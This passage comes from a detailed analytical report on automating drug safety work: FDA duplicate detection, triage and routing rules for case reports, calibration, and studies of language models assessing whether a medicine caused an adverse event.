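Whether a person checks the matches depends on how the FDA uses them. A reviewer who studies a case series can inspect each group of matched reports and choose a different representative report. CIOMS concludes that this "eliminates any risks" for case series, which is too strong, given how often the assessors in the PROTECT evaluation were overwhelmed. In statistical screening, nobody can confirm the matches one by one. When CIOMS published its report, the FDA planned to use the matches in screening but had not yet studied their effect on the results, and it lacked a solid quality assurance plan for routine operation.

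Wu and colleagues say that tools of this kind cut manual work by up to 60%, but that figure doesn't measure missed or false matches. In an early study, the FDA's algorithm found 77% of known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13% among reports on biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms), with a precision of at least 95% in both. Later versions reached F1 scores above 0.9 in some evaluations on drug reports. The gap between vaccines and biologics is a good reason to test these tools separately on each type of product.

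HHS classifies the use as neither "rights-impacting" nor "safety-impacting". That classification is hard to accept, since CIOMS warns that duplicates can cause both false and missed safety signals. According to the entry, only limited documentation is available for review inside the agency.

### What the FDA has automated since March 2026

On 11 March 2026, the FDA moved its drug reports to a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* says the platform includes AI tools for redacting identifying details and turning documents into data. Staff still examine the database regularly and enter possible signals in a tracking system.

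ThinkTrends, the supplier, makes the broader claim that its software takes in emailed forms, scanned documents and handwritten reports for AEMS, then extracts, classifies and codes their contents. Deswal (2026) reported the news in the trade press on 28 April, in *ThinkTrends’ Agentic AI Goes Live At FDA*. "Agentic" software plans and carries out several steps towards a goal.

| Task | Who describes the automation | Human check described | Error rate given |
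|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction and digitisation | FDA | None | None |
| Extraction, classification and coding | ThinkTrends | None | None |
| Duplicate detection | HHS and CIOMS | Reviewers can correct groups in case series | From validation only |

Staff may well check the extracted data, but neither the FDA's description of the platform nor the supplier's announcement mentions it. The FDA has promised human oversight of agentic AI in a different setting. Hogan Lovells' *FDA says agentic AI is used for premarket reviews*, a law firm's summary, reports that staff may choose to use such tools for tasks that include post-market surveillance. Because that use is voluntary, the promise is little evidence of human oversight for forms that pass through an intake system.

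The FDA expects its new platform to save about $120 million over five years compared with its seven old databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run. These savings are not evidence of accuracy either. The FDA attributes them to the platform's efficiency and does not say how much comes from AI. It has also begun to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly, so a failed redaction can expose a patient's identity almost at once, and correcting the record later does not undo the exposure.

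### What to automate, and with which checks

The evidence supports letting software extract case details into the form. A person should still check the fields that affect the reporting deadline (the date of receipt, the suspect medicine, the event and any mention of hospital, disability or death) against the source. The same person should read the original once, without highlighting, to look for anything the software left out. A company could stop checking every entry in fields where errors would be harmless once its correction records show that such errors are rare. The original document should always stay attached to the case so that later readers can find what the software missed.

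A company can scale back full checks of translations one language at a time, once corrections in that language have become few and trivial. A new language should start with a full check, however well translation works in the others.

**Coding.** Software can reasonably code wording that exactly matches a dictionary term, provided a person has confirmed that it describes the patient's own adverse event, because "liver failure" would also match if it referred to the patient's father. For looser descriptions, an accuracy of 87% to 90% is enough for software to suggest terms for a trained coder to choose from.

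Software can link likely duplicates across the whole database without human review, as long as it keeps both reports and every link can be undone. A person should confirm a match before an evaluator drops a report from a case series. For statistical screening, a regulator could run the calculation with and without the suspected duplicates and have a person examine the matches only where the result changes.

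## Designing the triage of case reports

Once a case is in the safety database, the organisation has to decide whether a person will read it and how soon. A triage system bases that decision on a score, usually an estimate of how likely the case is to matter. Any such system scores some cases wrongly, and the resulting harm depends heavily on what the organisation uses the score to decide.

### Six ways to use a score

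In the table, a critical case is one that needs a physician's prompt attention.

| Design | If a critical case scores too low | If a harmless case scores too high | Staff time, compared with reading every case once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the queue, with every case still read | Staff read it late | Staff read it early and other cases wait | The same |
| Close low-risk cases | Nobody reads it | Staff read it unnecessarily | Much less |
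| Fast-track clear high-risk cases and leave the rest in the normal queue | Staff read it at the usual time | A physician loses a few minutes | About the same |
| Pass uncertain cases to staff and let software settle the rest | Nobody reads it if the score looks certain | The company may treat it as urgent without a check | Less |
| Use software as a second reader after the human | The human's decision stands | Someone checks the case again | More |
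| Automate, with sampled checks | Nobody reads it unless it falls in the sample | The company may treat it as urgent without a check | Least |

Ordering the queue by score protects patients only if staff reach the end of it. If 400 cases arrive each day and staff read 380, the 20 lowest-scoring cases are left over, and newer cases with higher scores keep moving ahead of them. Those cases are in effect closed without anyone having approved it. A maximum waiting time prevents this, because a case that reaches the limit moves to the front whatever its score. For a serious case, the limit has to leave enough time to meet the 15-day reporting deadline.

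Sending only uncertain cases to staff is appealing because it focuses their time on the difficult ones. However, staff then don't see the cases that the software scores wrongly with near certainty. If a patient describes liver failure in words that the software associates with a skin complaint, the score may be very low, and no one will review the report.

If the human decides before seeing the software's answer, the software, as second reader, can only add to what the human found. Some indirect evidence supports this kind of pairing. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a 2026 paper on supervising clinical language models, cites a study across 16 specialties in which pharmacists working with a language model detected serious harm 1.5 times as well as pharmacists working alone. Those pharmacists used the model as a "co-pilot" and may have seen its answer before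 deciding, so the result might not apply to a check made afterwards.

### One hundred thousand reports

An invented example shows how much the design matters when the software stays the same. Of 100,000 reports, 2,000 are critical. The software sends 30,000 reports to staff, with a sensitivity of 98%.

| | Sent to staff | Closed pile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1,960 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Not critical | 28,040 | 69,960 | 98,000 |
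| Total | 30,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 |

If the company closes the 70,000 reports without human review, it saves about 11,700 hours, assuming ten minutes per review, but nobody reads the 40 critical cases among them. A random sample of one in fifty closed reports would include, on average, fewer than one of those critical cases.

Suppose that the company uses the same scores only to order a backlog, and that staff read 5,000 cases a week. They read 1,960 of the 2,000 critical cases within six weeks and the other 40 between the seventh week and the twentieth. The company saves no reading time, but no critical case goes unread. In an unordered backlog, a critical case would wait ten weeks on average. Even six weeks is far too long for a 15-day deadline, so a company with such a backlog would have to determine each case's seriousness before adding it to the queue.

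Staff also miss some critical cases. If they recognise 90% of the critical cases they read, they would find 1,800 by reading every report and 1,764 by reading only the 30,000. Closing the other reports unread would therefore lose 36 cases that staff would have found, out of the 40 those reports contain.

The company could also use some of the time it saved for a second reading. After the first, 28,236 of the 30,000 cases have not been recognised as critical, but 196 of them are. If a second person read all 28,236 and caught only half of the 196, the total found would rise to 1,862. That is more than staff would find by reading all 100,000 cases once, and the two readings together take about 58,000 reviews. This is probably the best argument for closing cases, but it fails if the software's real sensitivity is much below 98%.

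### When a review is worth its cost

Whether to send a particular case to a person depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the case matters;
- *s*, the chance that the reviewer recognises it if it does;
- *C*, the cost of missing it;
- *R*, the cost of a review.

If the company closes the case, its expected loss is *p* × *C*. If a person reviews the case, the company pays *R* and still suffers the loss when the reviewer fails to recognise the problem, so the expected cost is *R* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *C*. The review is the cheaper choice when

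*R* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *C* < *p* × *C*,

which simplifies to

***p* × *s* × *C* > *R*.**

If missing a critical case is as bad as doing 1,000 reviews, and reviewers recognise 90% of critical cases, the company should send a case to staff when the probability that it is critical is above 1 in 900, or about 0.11%. The average probability among the 70,000 closed cases is 40 in 70,000, or about 0.06%, so closing them seems reasonable.

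But some closed cases are more likely to be critical than the average. If the 10,000 highest-scoring closed cases contain 20 of the 40 critical ones, 0.2% of them are critical. The rule sends those 10,000 to staff and leaves the other 60,000 closed. A company should therefore apply the rule to the cases nearest the cutoff, where an extra hour of reading would find the largest number of critical cases.

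The hardest number to set is how much weight to give a missed critical case. Managers can set it without putting a price on a patient's life by deciding how many harmless reports they would have staff read to find one more critical case. Every cutoff implies such a number. A company that closes all 70,000 reports unread has decided against reading about 1,900 reports for each critical case its reviewers would recognise. An inspector can calculate this figure and ask who agreed to it.

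A missed case matters less if a later step would probably catch the mistake, and much more if the case may be the first sign of liver failure with a new medicine. If avoiding one such miss were worth 20,000 reviews, the cutoff would be about 1 in 18,000. Showing that a group of reports falls below that cutoff would take tens of thousands of checked cases, which few companies will have for one kind of event. For such events, a fixed rule that sends every case to a person is better than a score.

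Under this rule, if reviewers recognised only 45% of critical cases, the cutoff would double and the company would send them fewer cases. A review that misses the problem achieves little, so the arithmetic is correct, but the company should respond by improving the review or using a more specialised reviewer.

### Calibration

The rule works only if *p* is calibrated. For example, about 2 in 100 of the cases that the software scores at 2% should turn out to matter. To check this, a company groups past cases with similar scores, adds up the probabilities in each group and compares the total with the number of cases that mattered.

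Suppose the software gave those 10,000 borderline cases an average probability of 0.05%, predicting five critical cases when there are really 20. The company would close all 10,000 because 0.05% is below the cutoff of 0.11%. With the true probability of 0.2%, the rule would have sent them to staff.

The area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of ranking, does not reveal poor calibration. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case that matters scores higher than a randomly chosen case that doesn't. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Dividing every probability by four would leave the order of the cases and the AUC unchanged, but the routing rule would then close many cases it should have sent to staff. Calibration therefore matters a great deal if an organisation uses the probabilities to close cases, but little if it only uses them to order its queue.

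Decisions to close cases depend on low probabilities, which are the hardest to verify. If 10,000 cases each have a true probability of 0.05% of being critical, the group could easily contain anywhere from one critical case to ten by chance. Calibration can also fail when the mix of reports changes, for example after a new medicine is launched, so a company needs to repeat the check.

Language models add a further difficulty because confident wording does not measure how likely an answer is to be correct. *Confident but unsupported*, a 2026 audit of how language models assess liver injury from medicines, warns that fluent clinical answers can seem decisive even when the supporting evidence is weak or missing. Before a company uses a language model's stated confidence to route cases, it should test that confidence against known outcomes, as it would any other score.

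### What the Dutch centre found

The Netherlands Pharmacovigilance Centre Lareb has published two attempts to predict which reports need clinical review. Its assessors are mostly doctors and pharmacists. According to Lareb's *Triage individual case safety reports using prediction model* (2022), they look through most incoming reports by hand to decide which need further assessment. Lareb closes a report that doesn't need it by storing it in the database with its codes, without clinical review.

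*Development of a multivariate prediction model to identify individual case safety reports* (Gosselt, Bazelmans and colleagues, 2022) describes the first attempt, which used 30,424 reports received between October 2017 and February 2021, excluding vaccine reports and reports from manufacturers. The team counted a report as important if staff had discussed it at a signal detection meeting, which they had done for 1,439 reports (4.7%). The researchers trained three kinds of model on 70% of the reports, using 19 structured facts about the patient, the medicine and the event, and tested them on the rest.

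The best AUC was 0.75. When the researchers set the cutoff low enough to catch every important report in the test, the model correctly ruled out only 5% of the unimportant ones. In 10,000 reports with the same mix, it would close about 480 and leave staff to read some 9,500. Precision was also 5%, barely better than picking reports at random. Despite its AUC, the model would have saved almost no work for an organisation unwilling to miss any important report.

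The strongest predictors were sensible. They included whether the event was missing from the product information, whether it was serious, and whether it returned when the patient took the medicine again. The model did about as well with nine predictors as with all 19. The team concluded that the model needed more information, perhaps from free text, before anyone used it.

Lieber, Gosselt and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing for automated triage and prioritization*, added free text and reached an AUC of 0.921. They used 49,928 reports, again without vaccines. Their model combined 100 decision trees that drew on 175 features, including 33 words that experts considered important.

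The improvement is harder to interpret because the team also changed how it determined whether a report was important. It now used assessors' judgments of whether each report needed in-depth review, rather than discussion at a meeting. Assessors had marked 36.5% of the reports as needing such review. The researchers acknowledge that the wording of the reports contributed little.

The length of the free text was one feature that did contribute. Lareb adds follow-up information to the same field, and its staff request follow-up more often for interesting cases. A long text may therefore partly reflect a human decision that the case was worth pursuing. A new report has no follow-up yet, so the model could do worse at the time of triage. A fairer test would use only the text available on the day each report arrived.

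Lieber and colleagues report an accuracy of 84.8%, a precision of 89.3% and a recall of 86.4%. With 36.5% of reports needing review, these figures are consistent only if precision and recall describe how well the model recognised reports that did *not* need review. If so, its sensitivity for reports that did need review was about 82%. Of every 1,000 reports, the model would close about 614, including about 66 (roughly one in nine) that needed a clinician.

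If only 82% of critical cases reach staff, closing some reports unread so that staff can read the rest twice is not justified. In the example of 100,000 reports, staff would receive 1,640 of the 2,000 critical cases. Even if they recognized all 1,640, they would find fewer than the 1,800 they would normally find by reading every report.

A lower cutoff would miss fewer reports and send more to staff. The researchers used Youden's index to choose the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of unimportant cases correctly ruled out). The index is a common way to summarise a model, but it ignores the consequences of missing a report, so a cutoff chosen this way is unsuitable as a routing rule.

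Both teams also changed the mix of reports used for training. Gosselt's team randomly dropped unimportant reports, and Lieber's repeated important ones. This can help a model recognise a rare group, but it inflates the predicted probabilities for that group. If half the training reports are important but only 4.7% of reports are in practice, a raw score of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 4.7%, and a raw score of 10% to about 0.5%. The correction multiplies the score's odds by the real odds of an important report and divides by the odds in the training data. Lieber's team reports no measure that would show whether its scores were calibrated.

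The paper recommends using the model to rank reports that assessors still review, which suits the model's performance. But it also suggests that if reports increase but staffing doesn't, assessors could review only those with very high probabilities. Reports below the cutoff would then go unreviewed, and the cutoff would depend on the number of staff rather than on the harm a missed report could do. A centre that makes this change should approve and test it as a new design.

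### The FDA's search for useful reports

The FDA has worked on the related question of whether a report contains enough useful evidence for an evaluator to judge a possible link between a medicine and an event. Its early work was small. One project built its answer key from 326 reports chosen for convenience, with the hope of eventually ranking a database of more than 11 million.

In *Towards Automating Adverse Event Review*, Muñoz, Dal Pan and colleagues (2020) tested a model against FDA reviewers' past decisions. Of the 10,381 reports that FDA staff had evaluated in 69 safety reviews, the researchers counted 2,115 as useful because the reviewers had included them in a case series supporting a label change. The model's AUC was 0.71 overall, but ranged from 0.58 to 0.74 depending on the safety issue. At 0.58, its ranking is not much better than chance, so a single figure for the whole database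 would mislead an evaluator working on one of the harder issues.

A report was more likely to be useful if the event was on a list of especially important medical events, or if the patient improved after stopping the medicine. The strongest predictor of exclusion was death as the only reported outcome, which multiplied the odds by 2.7, probably because many of these reports contain little detail. An evaluator building a case series can reasonably set them aside, but a company that closed its lowest-scoring cases would be closing reports of deaths.

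The model measures how useful a report is as evidence, not how urgently someone should act on it. A report of a death with no other details is poor evidence about the cause, but it is a very good reason to call the doctor who sent it. A triage system therefore needs separate scores for how important a report is and how much information it contains. Reports with high importance scores and low information scores should go to the staff who request follow-up.

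Ball and Dal Pan describe later FDA work on the information score, using algorithms trained to separate reports with enough information for a causality assessment from those without. The best had F1 scores above 0.80. Algorithms for other parts of causality assessment did worse, so they suggested first using the software to identify low-value reports. This is sound if evaluators still read those reports last, but an F1 of 0.80 is too low to justify closing them unread.

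### Checks that send a case to a person

A triage system can also route a case because of an error in the software's own output. In *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2025) propose checks, which they call guardrails, for language models that invent information. They tested the guardrails with a model that translates case reports, turning their fields and free text into a readable narrative.

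One guardrail checks for incorrect medicine names and adverse event terms. In its simplest form, such a check compares the medicines named in the source document with those in the generated narrative. If the source lists amlodipine, a blood pressure medicine, and the narrative lists amiloride, a diuretic, the case goes to a person. The check is easy to run and audit, but it cannot detect when a correctly named medicine is given the wrong role, for example when the narrative presents the suspect tablet as something the patient merely took at the same time.

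Another guardrail marks passages where the output is uncertain. A language model builds text in small pieces and calculates a probability for each possible next piece. When several options have similar probabilities, the software can highlight the passage. These highlights reflect uncertainty about wording, which only partly overlaps with uncertainty about facts, so the software may highlight a harmless choice between "tablet" and "pill" and leave a false admission date unmarked. A company should therefore measure what share of errors fall inside the highlighted passages before it lets reviewers skip the rest.

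The software should hold back text containing a wrong medicine name until a person has corrected it, because the name is almost certainly an error. An uncertain passage may be correct, so highlighting it for the person who reads the case is usually enough.

Hakim and colleagues write that their guardrails eliminate certain key errors, including incorrect drug safety terms. That may be true of a name that fails a dictionary check, but it is little evidence that the guardrails prevent omissions or wrong roles. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 systematic review, treats the work as a position paper.

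### Why a score with human review can be an upper bound

Some studies estimate how well software and staff would perform together without involving any staff. Zhou and Li (2026) did this in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, using 300 messages that patients had sent to an online medical service. Language models sorted each message into one of four groups: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent review by a clinician, or emergency care. Routing these messages is the same problem as routing drug safety reports.

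In one simulation, two models label each message. The system accepts the label if they agree and passes the message to a person if they disagree. The pair with the best final result, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B, sent 42.7% of the messages to a person. The combined system's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four groups, was 0.708, compared with 0.464 for the better model alone.

That improvement assumes the person labels every escalated message correctly. Zhou and Li therefore call the result an upper bound and warn that real reviewers may be less consistent, especially because the escalated messages are the ambiguous ones. In terms of the routing rule, the simulation sets *s* to 100% for the cases where it is probably lowest.

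The system sent about 128 of the 300 messages to a hypothetical reviewer. The models agreed on the other 172, but only about 97 of those labels (56.4%) were correct. With a perfect reviewer, the system would label about 225 of the 300 messages correctly. If the reviewer labels only 80% of the escalated messages correctly, the total falls to about 199.

Better reviewers could not have corrected the other 75 messages, because the models agreed on the wrong label and no person reviewed them. Most of those errors probably overstated the urgency, since GPT-4o-mini placed only about 16 of the 300 messages in too low a group. Even so, agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right. When they agreed that a message needed urgent review, they were correct only about a quarter of the time, though agreement on self-care was far more reliable. The researchers suggest testing automatic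 acceptance only for self-care, with audits, and having people review every message labeled urgent or emergency.

The study also provides a small test of stated confidence. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first labeled the messages, and the researchers then corrected its labels by hand. They changed 38% of the labels in the main set and still changed 15% in a separate set of 40 messages chosen because the model's confidence was high.

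The results are limited because only 26 of the messages were emergencies, the two people who set the correct labels were researchers rather than clinicians, and more capable models than the six tested were already available. Stronger models might agree on the right answer more often, but the estimate would still be only an upper bound until someone measured what real reviewers do with the cases they receive.

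### Setting the order of the rules

A company that wants to combine these methods has to decide which one takes priority when they conflict. Wu and colleagues ask for explicit decisions about where human review takes place and what happens when a reviewer and the software disagree. For case reports, a reasonable order is:

1. Fixed rules come first. Any mention of death, a hospital stay or an event missing from the label sends the case to a person, whatever its score.
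2. A failed check on a medicine name or event term also sends the case to a person.
3. The system orders the remaining cases by *p* × *s* × *C*, with a maximum waiting time.
4. The company closes cases only in groups where it has verified the low probabilities. Closed cases stay searchable and continue to count in statistical screening.

Every follow-up should trigger a new score and a new pass through the fixed rules, even if the case is closed. Suppose the woman with the yellow skin had mentioned only a change in colour when she first called, and the system had closed her case. If the software then just attached the hospital's letter about acute liver failure to the closed case, nobody would read the diagnosis.

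If a reviewer overrules the software, the reviewer's decision should take effect at once, and the company should keep the software's original score with it. If the reviewer dismisses a case that the software scored as very likely to matter, a second person should read the case before it closes. If the company sets the threshold for a second reading high enough, few cases will meet it, and those are the cases where a second person is most likely to find something the first reviewer missed.

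## Judging whether the medicine caused the event

When a case reaches a safety physician, they have to judge whether the medicine caused the event. Nobody can see what would have happened to the same patient without the medicine, so they have to infer the cause from whatever the report contains.

### What a reviewer weighs

**Timing.** The event has to come after the first dose, and the delay has to fit that kind of harm. An allergic rash can appear within hours, while liver injury often takes weeks, so a six-week delay is plausible in the invented case of the woman with yellow skin.

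If the patient improves after stopping the medicine (dechallenge), the medicine is more likely to have caused the event. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many illnesses improve anyway and doctors usually start a treatment at the same time.

If the event returns when the patient takes the medicine again (rechallenge), the evidence that the medicine caused it is much stronger. Few doctors would restart a tablet that may have caused liver failure, so this evidence is rare. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, found such evidence in 6,228 of the 1,484,350 cases in the FDA's 2024 data, or 0.4%.

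Viral hepatitis, gallstones or paracetamol could also explain the woman's jaundice. If the report mentions none of them, the hospital may have ruled them out, or nobody may have checked for them.

**Mechanism and earlier reports.** A link is more believable if the medicine has a known way of causing the harm, or if earlier reports describe the same harm. However, the first patients harmed by a new medicine will have no earlier reports to support a link, and drug safety review most needs to catch their cases.

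### One case, two methods

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, scores this evidence using ten questions, each worth between −1 and +2 points. A total of 0 or less means "doubtful", 1 to 4 "possible", 5 to 8 "probable" and 9 or more "definite".

The following example is a real report from a review by Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues (2025). A pharmacist reported that a 50-year-old man developed hives on the day he took ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic. He stopped it, took a steroid and recovered within a day. He was also taking paracetamol, and the report does not include the reason he needed the antibiotic. The scores below are the author's own.

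| Question | Sceptical score | Generous score | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | +1 | +1 | Hives are a known reaction to ciprofloxacin. |
| Did the event follow the medicine? | +2 | +2 | Both happened on the same day, but the hour is unknown. |
| Did it improve on stopping? | 0 | +1 | The steroid may have helped, and hives often fade within a day. |
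| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Paracetamol or an infection might explain the hives. |
| Does objective evidence confirm it? | 0 | +1 | Hives are visible, but the report does not mention an examination. |
| Other five questions | 0 | 0 | The report has no evidence on restarting, placebo, drug levels, dose changes or earlier reactions. |
| Total | 2 (possible) | 7 (probable) | |

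Both readings are defensible, yet their scores differ by five points, three of which come from the question about other causes. Although the points are added exactly, the total depends on inexact answers.

The other common method, the WHO-UMC system, comes from the World Health Organization and Uppsala Monitoring Centre. The assessor chooses a category without scoring points: "certain", "probable", "possible", "unlikely", or one of two others for reports that need more data or that nobody can assess. "Probable" and "possible" both require reasonable timing and differ mainly in whether another illness or medicine could also explain the event. The category for the hives therefore again depends on how the assessor judges the paracetamol and the infection. Unlike the WHO-UMC system, the Naranjo scale records which answer decided the result, which helps an auditor.

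### How far experts agree

Wu and colleagues take the 61% agreement on yes-or-no causality questions from Han and colleagues (2017), who were building an automated tool for assessing FDA reports.

Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Two people who each answer "yes" at random half the time agree in 50% of cases. Researchers therefore often use kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

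κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. If two reviewers would agree by chance in 50% of cases, 61% agreement gives a kappa of 0.22. Three reviewers would all agree by chance in 25% of cases, so the same 61% would give 0.48.

Other results for human assessors vary widely. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2007 study by Arimone and colleagues in which five senior experts assessed 31 pairs of medicine and event. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.05 overall and 0.12 on the search for causes other than the medicine.

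Ha and colleagues' three experts did far better, with a kappa of 0.76 in the main study, but they had prepared. They missed their target for agreement in a first trial of five cases, so they discussed how to interpret the WHO-UMC criteria and tried five more. Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026) report in *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* that a pharmacist and a company doctor agreed on every question in all 150 reports, probably more because they shared rules than because the cases were easy.

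A company therefore has to measure its own human baseline rather than take one from the literature. To do this, it has its assessors judge the same company reports independently and records how often they agree.

### What "accuracy" can mean

Most studies of automated causality assessment count an answer as correct if it matches the experts' answer, but a match is ambiguous when experts disagree this much.

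Suppose two reviewers are each right with probability *q* and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

If the two reviewers agree in 61% of cases, *q* is about 0.73, so a machine that was always right would match either reviewer in only 73% of cases. A machine that matched one of them in 90% of cases would have to share many of that person's mistakes. These figures are only illustrative because real reviewers' errors are not independent, but a higher match with one expert is not always better.

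A panel gives a better answer key than a single reviewer. A majority vote of three such reviewers would be right in about 83% of cases, because their separate mistakes partly cancel out. The gain disappears if all three learned the same wrong rule.

When some categories are much more common than others, agreement is inflated, just as overall accuracy is. If experts call 65 of 100 cases "possible", a program that always answers "possible" will agree with them 65% of the time, so studies should report this baseline beside any agreement figure.

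### A network that predicts the expert

The Porto Pharmacovigilance Centre, one of Portugal's regional centres, has used software for causality assessment since 2018. The software is a Bayesian network, which links factors such as the suspect medicine, the features of the reaction and what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the medicine. Experts defined the network's structure, and the data came from more than 12 years of the centre's reports and assessments. For each new report, the network calculates the probability of each level of causality.

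For the man with hives, the network gave an 83.15% probability that the centre's expert would choose "probable". A hurried reader could easily mistake this for the probability that ciprofloxacin caused the hives.

Algarvio and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 71.4% for the top level, "definitive", and 87.3% for "probable". They also say every error was "conservative", meaning that the network chose the level just below the expert's. These claims conflict. If the network erred only by choosing too low a level, all its "definitive" ratings would be correct, because no level is higher. Either some ratings were too high, or the percentages measure something else, such as the share of the expert's "definitive" cases that the network recognised. Calling the errors conservative is also questionable, since underrating a medicine's role can delay a warning.

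The network cut processing times from days to hours and helps the centre meet its deadlines when experts are unavailable. Algarvio and colleagues acknowledge that it may repeat the biases of the expert whose cases shaped it. When they wrote in 2025, nobody had updated it with newer reports, so it did not reflect the large number of COVID-19 vaccine reports in 2021, many of them from patients rather than health professionals.

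### Language models against expert panels

Abate and colleagues (2025) were the first to test general-purpose language models on this task, using 150 COVID-19 vaccine reports and the WHO's causality algorithm for vaccines. ChatGPT-3.5-turbo reached 34% adherence to the algorithm, according to Heckmann and colleagues' July paper. Ha and colleagues cite 71% for ChatGPT and 53% for Gemini 1.5 Pro from the same study. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, explain that these higher figures are medians for single questions. Errors accumulate across questions, so three independent answers that each match 71% of the time will all match only about 36% of the time.

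In May 2026, Heckmann and colleagues published a test of three small models trained on medical text (TinyLlama 1.1B, Medicine LLaMA-3 8B and MedLLaMA v20), using 140 FDA drug reports and ten vaccine reports. Medicine LLaMA-3 8B did best, matching the assessors' final Naranjo category in 63.3% of cases. When the same model used a second method, which the paper calls WHO-UMC but describes as the vaccine algorithm, the match fell to 23.3%. Most reports fell into the "possible" category, so a program that always gave that answer might have done as well as the best model. The models also sometimes copied parts of their instructions as an answer, so a correct score did not prove that the model had used the evidence.

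The July study tested a much larger general model, GPT-5.2, on 723 FDA reports that three master's students and a company doctor had scored. Its final Naranjo category matched theirs in only 45% of cases. Heckmann and colleagues then adjusted the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and the match rose to 72% on 100 reports.

That rise is weak evidence of better judgement. The researchers searched for good temperatures using a score that included the match with the experts' answers, which nobody has for a new report. No temperature worked better on average, so the study did not identify a setting to use in practice. The published percentages also imply that the experts had called 65 of the 100 reports "possible" and 35 "doubtful". Answering "possible" every time would therefore have matched the experts on 65% of reports, well above the original 45%. When the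 researchers repeated the search with a different target, the match was 64% with one search method and 61% with another, both slightly below that 65%.

Ha and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the WHO-UMC categories. They ran each model five times on 55 FDA cases containing 337 medicine-event pairs. With its best instructions, GPT-5.4 matched the panel in 69% of assessments and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%. The cases were unusually well documented because every medicine had to have exact start and end dates. Of the 6,228 cases with a recurrence on restarting, only 30 met the study's entry criteria. The models also received tidy summaries instead of raw narratives.

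Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on "unlikely" and "probable" but recognised only 28% of the assessments that the experts had called "possible". It labelled the other assessments in this group "unlikely" (41%) or "probable" (32%). Ha and colleagues suggest using such a model for initial triage and sending the cases it calls "possible" to experts. By their figures, that rule would miss about 72% of the assessments that the experts had called "possible".

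**Four agents and a human scorer.** MARCA, the system Lopez and colleagues published in October 2026, divides the work among four software agents. One searches the medical literature, one checks the medicine's label, one decides whether the event is an observable sign or a symptom that only the patient can feel, and one writes a clinical assessment. The agents use Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The final scores came from a junior human assessor, who read the agents' output and assigned the Naranjo points.

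The 79% match is therefore the result of a person working with software. Apparently the same junior assessor also drafted the reference answers, which a senior expert reviewed, so some of the match may come from one person agreeing with themselves. One report supplied 371 of the 1,562 medicine-event pairs.

MARCA can also look up how experts scored similar cases. Lopez and colleagues tested this on 60 pairs where the first answers had disagreed with the experts on at least one of three difficult questions. On the question about objective evidence, agreement rose from 18% to 100%. But because the cases were chosen for disagreement, almost any second attempt would look better. The team also could not confirm that the saved scores came from the original retrieval runs.

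| Study | System | Material | Reference | Final category matched | Score for always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heckmann and colleagues, May 2026 | Medicine LLaMA-3 8B | 150 reports | Two assessors | 63% | Possibly similar |
| Heckmann and colleagues, July 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 100 of 723 reports | Four assessors, by consensus | 45% (72% after tuning) | 65% |
| Ha and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 337 pairs | Majority of three experts | 69% | 61% |
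| Ha and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 337 pairs | Majority of three experts | 80% | 61% |
| Lopez and colleagues | MARCA with a human scorer | 1,562 pairs | Junior assessor, senior review | 79% | 56% |

Readers cannot use the rows to rank the systems, because the reports, methods and experts differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the strongest result for software working alone. The newest model in these studies is a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, and later models may do better.

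*AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) is Ohta, Ota and Ohta's plan for a review of the whole subject, which may give a fuller picture. They found no existing review and expect to submit their results by the end of December 2026.

### Filling gaps with confidence

In the FDA's preliminary pilot on a single case series, the language model accepted ambiguous cases that human reviewers considered impossible to assess reliably. Wu and colleagues add that the model and the reviewers largely agreed about clear cases at either extreme, so the model was overconfident mainly about the cases in between.

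In their May study, Heckmann and colleagues noted that human assessors often answered "unknown" when evidence was missing, while the medical models gave firm answers. Similarly, in their July study, the human assessors gave no points for timing in 99% of reports because the treatment dates were missing, while GPT-5.2 often inferred the timing from context and gave the full two points.

If software treats a report with a missing date as complete, staff might not call the hospital to ask for the date, and the report might enter a case series as stronger evidence than it is.

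On some questions, the models rate the medicine's role lower than human reviewers do. GPT-5.2 was stricter than the assessors about objective evidence in 247 reports. On the question about other causes, the MARCA scores were lower than the experts' in 205 pairs and higher in only 23. Lowering every score to correct for overrating would therefore not solve the problem. For missing dates, a fixed rule that sets the timing answer to "unknown" would be a better remedy, and MARCA's retrieval instructions contain a rule of this kind.

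### Reacting to details that should not matter

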